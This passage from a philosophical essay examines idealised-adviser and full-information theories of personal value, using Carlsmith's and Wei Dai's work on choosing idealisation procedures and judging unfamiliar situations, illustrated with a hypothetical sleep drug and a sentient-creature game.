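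A weaker requirement makes the adviser more plausible and more like the person she advises, but also less useful. If the actual person can't grasp what decades without sleep would be like, an adviser with the same limits can't either. She could correct errors about wages or side effects, but might have nothing reliable to add about the parts of the outcome that are hardest to evaluate.

Another option is to accept a rough ranking. Stephen Campbell, whose work Gwern summarises, would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to break ties. He thinks the ranking should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise. Gwern also rejects the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because no moral system could meet it. This leniency is sensible if the adviser is gathering evidence about what is good, but harder to accept if her wants are what make things good, because then her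 ranking has nothing else to be accurate about.

Defenders can also hope that informed judges would mostly agree. Mill relied on such agreement to rank pleasures. One of Gwern's readers suggests that where the judges disagree, the lives may not be comparable. If some informed versions of a woman recommend the sleepless life and others recommend an ordinary one, perhaps neither is better for her. This is a reasonable answer for one person choosing between two good lives, but it is less satisfying for a government, which needs some way to decide for millions of people who may each be divided in this way.

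### Choosing how to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He criticises idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The word "because" excludes the view that reflection merely helps people discover values that exist anyway. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept idealising subjectivism himself.

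The view works well for simple factual mistakes. In one example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot that isn't conscious. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Conflicts between beliefs are harder. Giovanni believes three things: that he must let his expensive suit get ruined if that is the only way to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but learning more facts may not tell him which. An idealising procedure has to resolve such conflicts, and two procedures may do it differently. The result may even depend on the order in which a person reads certain books.

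Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this may see it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. Her idealised values therefore depend on whether the idealisation procedure includes reading the novel.

In a more extreme example, Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to create immensely complex patterns of light, for reasons no human could understand, and warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has understood something precious or gone badly wrong.

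He considers three ways of choosing the right procedure and finds problems with each:

1. We could choose one without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But information doesn't resolve conflicts like Giovanni's, and if we also require empathy or calm, we are making a value judgment that these are improvements.
2. We could use the procedure she favours now. But she may be torn between several, and we would be treating her present opinion about procedures as if it could not be mistaken.
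3. We could use the procedure she would favour after idealisation. But we would first need a procedure for idealising her. And almost any procedure might pass this test, since brainwashed people can approve of brainwashing, as the citizens of Huxley's World State do.

If Carlsmith is right, people need values to choose a procedure, so the procedure can't supply all their values. This is a serious problem for the asymmetry claim, because two people could agree on every fact, reflect without making any mistakes and still disagree.

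Reflection can still be useful, as Carlsmith recognises, because different procedures may agree about a great deal. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Such agreement can sometimes settle a decision about a technology. Suppose three defensible procedures value outcome A of the sleep drug at +10, +8 and +12, and outcome B at −5, −2 and +4. With probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the expected values are +1, +2 and +7.2. All three are positive, so a government could allow the drug without deciding which procedure is right. But if the second procedure valued B at −8, its expected value would be 3.2 − 4.8 = −1.6, and the government would have to choose between the procedures.

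Carlsmith thinks that people facing such a choice should treat their idealised selves as advisers, not authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. He thinks people have to decide at some point what to value, and he compares this to existentialism's emphasis on choosing who to be. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

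Moral realists who think that value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes can avoid part of this problem by saying that a good procedure is one that tends to lead people to the truth. On this view, if two procedures disagree about an outcome, at least one has gone wrong. This explains what would make a procedure good but doesn't give anyone a way to recognise one, because nobody can check an evaluation as they could check a forecast. Agreement among careful thinkers would be some evidence of truth, though they might agree only because humans share many attitudes.

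Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, argues that facts about value can help explain what people believe and do. This makes him a realist, but he also thinks that a person's good consists in what an informed version of that person would want, so he still has to say which way of informing people counts. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals, which include making value independent of subjective opinion.

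### Judgment in unfamiliar situations

Full-information theories assume that people will judge better when they know more. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai questions whether human values are reliable in situations very different from those in which people formed them. Dai compares people to machine learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples. A program that recognises animals in ordinary photographs may fail on unusual ones, and someone can alter a picture slightly to make the program misidentify it. Dai sees no reason to think that human value judgments are free of similar problems.

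In a related discussion, he imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful future computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. She wonders whether she may switch it off, and whether saving it first would be enough if she never intends to resume it. It may also matter whether identical creatures live in other copies of the game. She could know everything about how the program works and still have no feeling she could trust about any of these questions. She can't play safe by leaving the game on, because if the creatures don't matter, she would be wasting resources that could do good elsewhere.

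Dai worries that even AI systems designed to help people could create such situations faster than people can think through the moral questions they raise. These systems might quickly give people great new powers, offer them experiences they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A society can spend decades arguing about the contraceptive pill, but it could not give the same attention to a hundred equally disruptive inventions arriving in one year.

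Dai argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often human values fail. One reader asked what it would mean for them to fail. A program that labels a cat as a dog is wrong, but if value depends on people's attitudes, their reactions to a strange outcome might simply be their values. Dai replied that these reactions are probably close to random outside a small range of situations, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random reactions as what someone really values. This is plausible, but separating real values from random reactions requires some standard, and choosing one raises Carlsmith's problem again.

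An AI safety researcher replied more hopefully that people's quick, intuitive judgments may well go wrong in unfamiliar situations, but that people can also reason slowly and explicitly, and so notice that a situation is unfamiliar. This ability has already helped humans do well in environments very unlike those they evolved in. The woman with the computer game, for example, can recognise that her feelings about pets conflict with her feelings about toys, and distrust both.

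Dai partly agrees. He thinks explicit reasoning may eventually reach correct judgments if people have enough time and can talk with others who mean well. But it can be wrong for a long time first, and perhaps only a few people are good enough at it. Intuition and reasoning can also check each other. Someone whose theory of society implies that she should help to kill a whole class of people ought to take her horror at the idea seriously. But wishful thinking can mislead both at once, and a person may be so sure of one that she ignores the other. Dai suggests that Nazism and cults succeeded by exploiting such weaknesses.

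He has also considered letting idealised people make the final judgment while living in a safe, familiar environment where nobody can manipulate them. This conflicts with Sobel's second premise, since people so sheltered might not know what unfamiliar lives are like. Another participant in the discussion answered that these people could choose new experiences when they felt ready. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly proposed idealising people in small steps, with each person approving each step before it is taken.

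Small steps are possible only if the decision can wait. A government could license the sleep drug for a few thousand volunteers and watch them for ten years, if workers in other countries weren't already taking it. The woman with the computer game could save the game and think for as long as she liked, but one of the questions she can't answer is whether it is wrong to leave the creatures switched off in the meantime.
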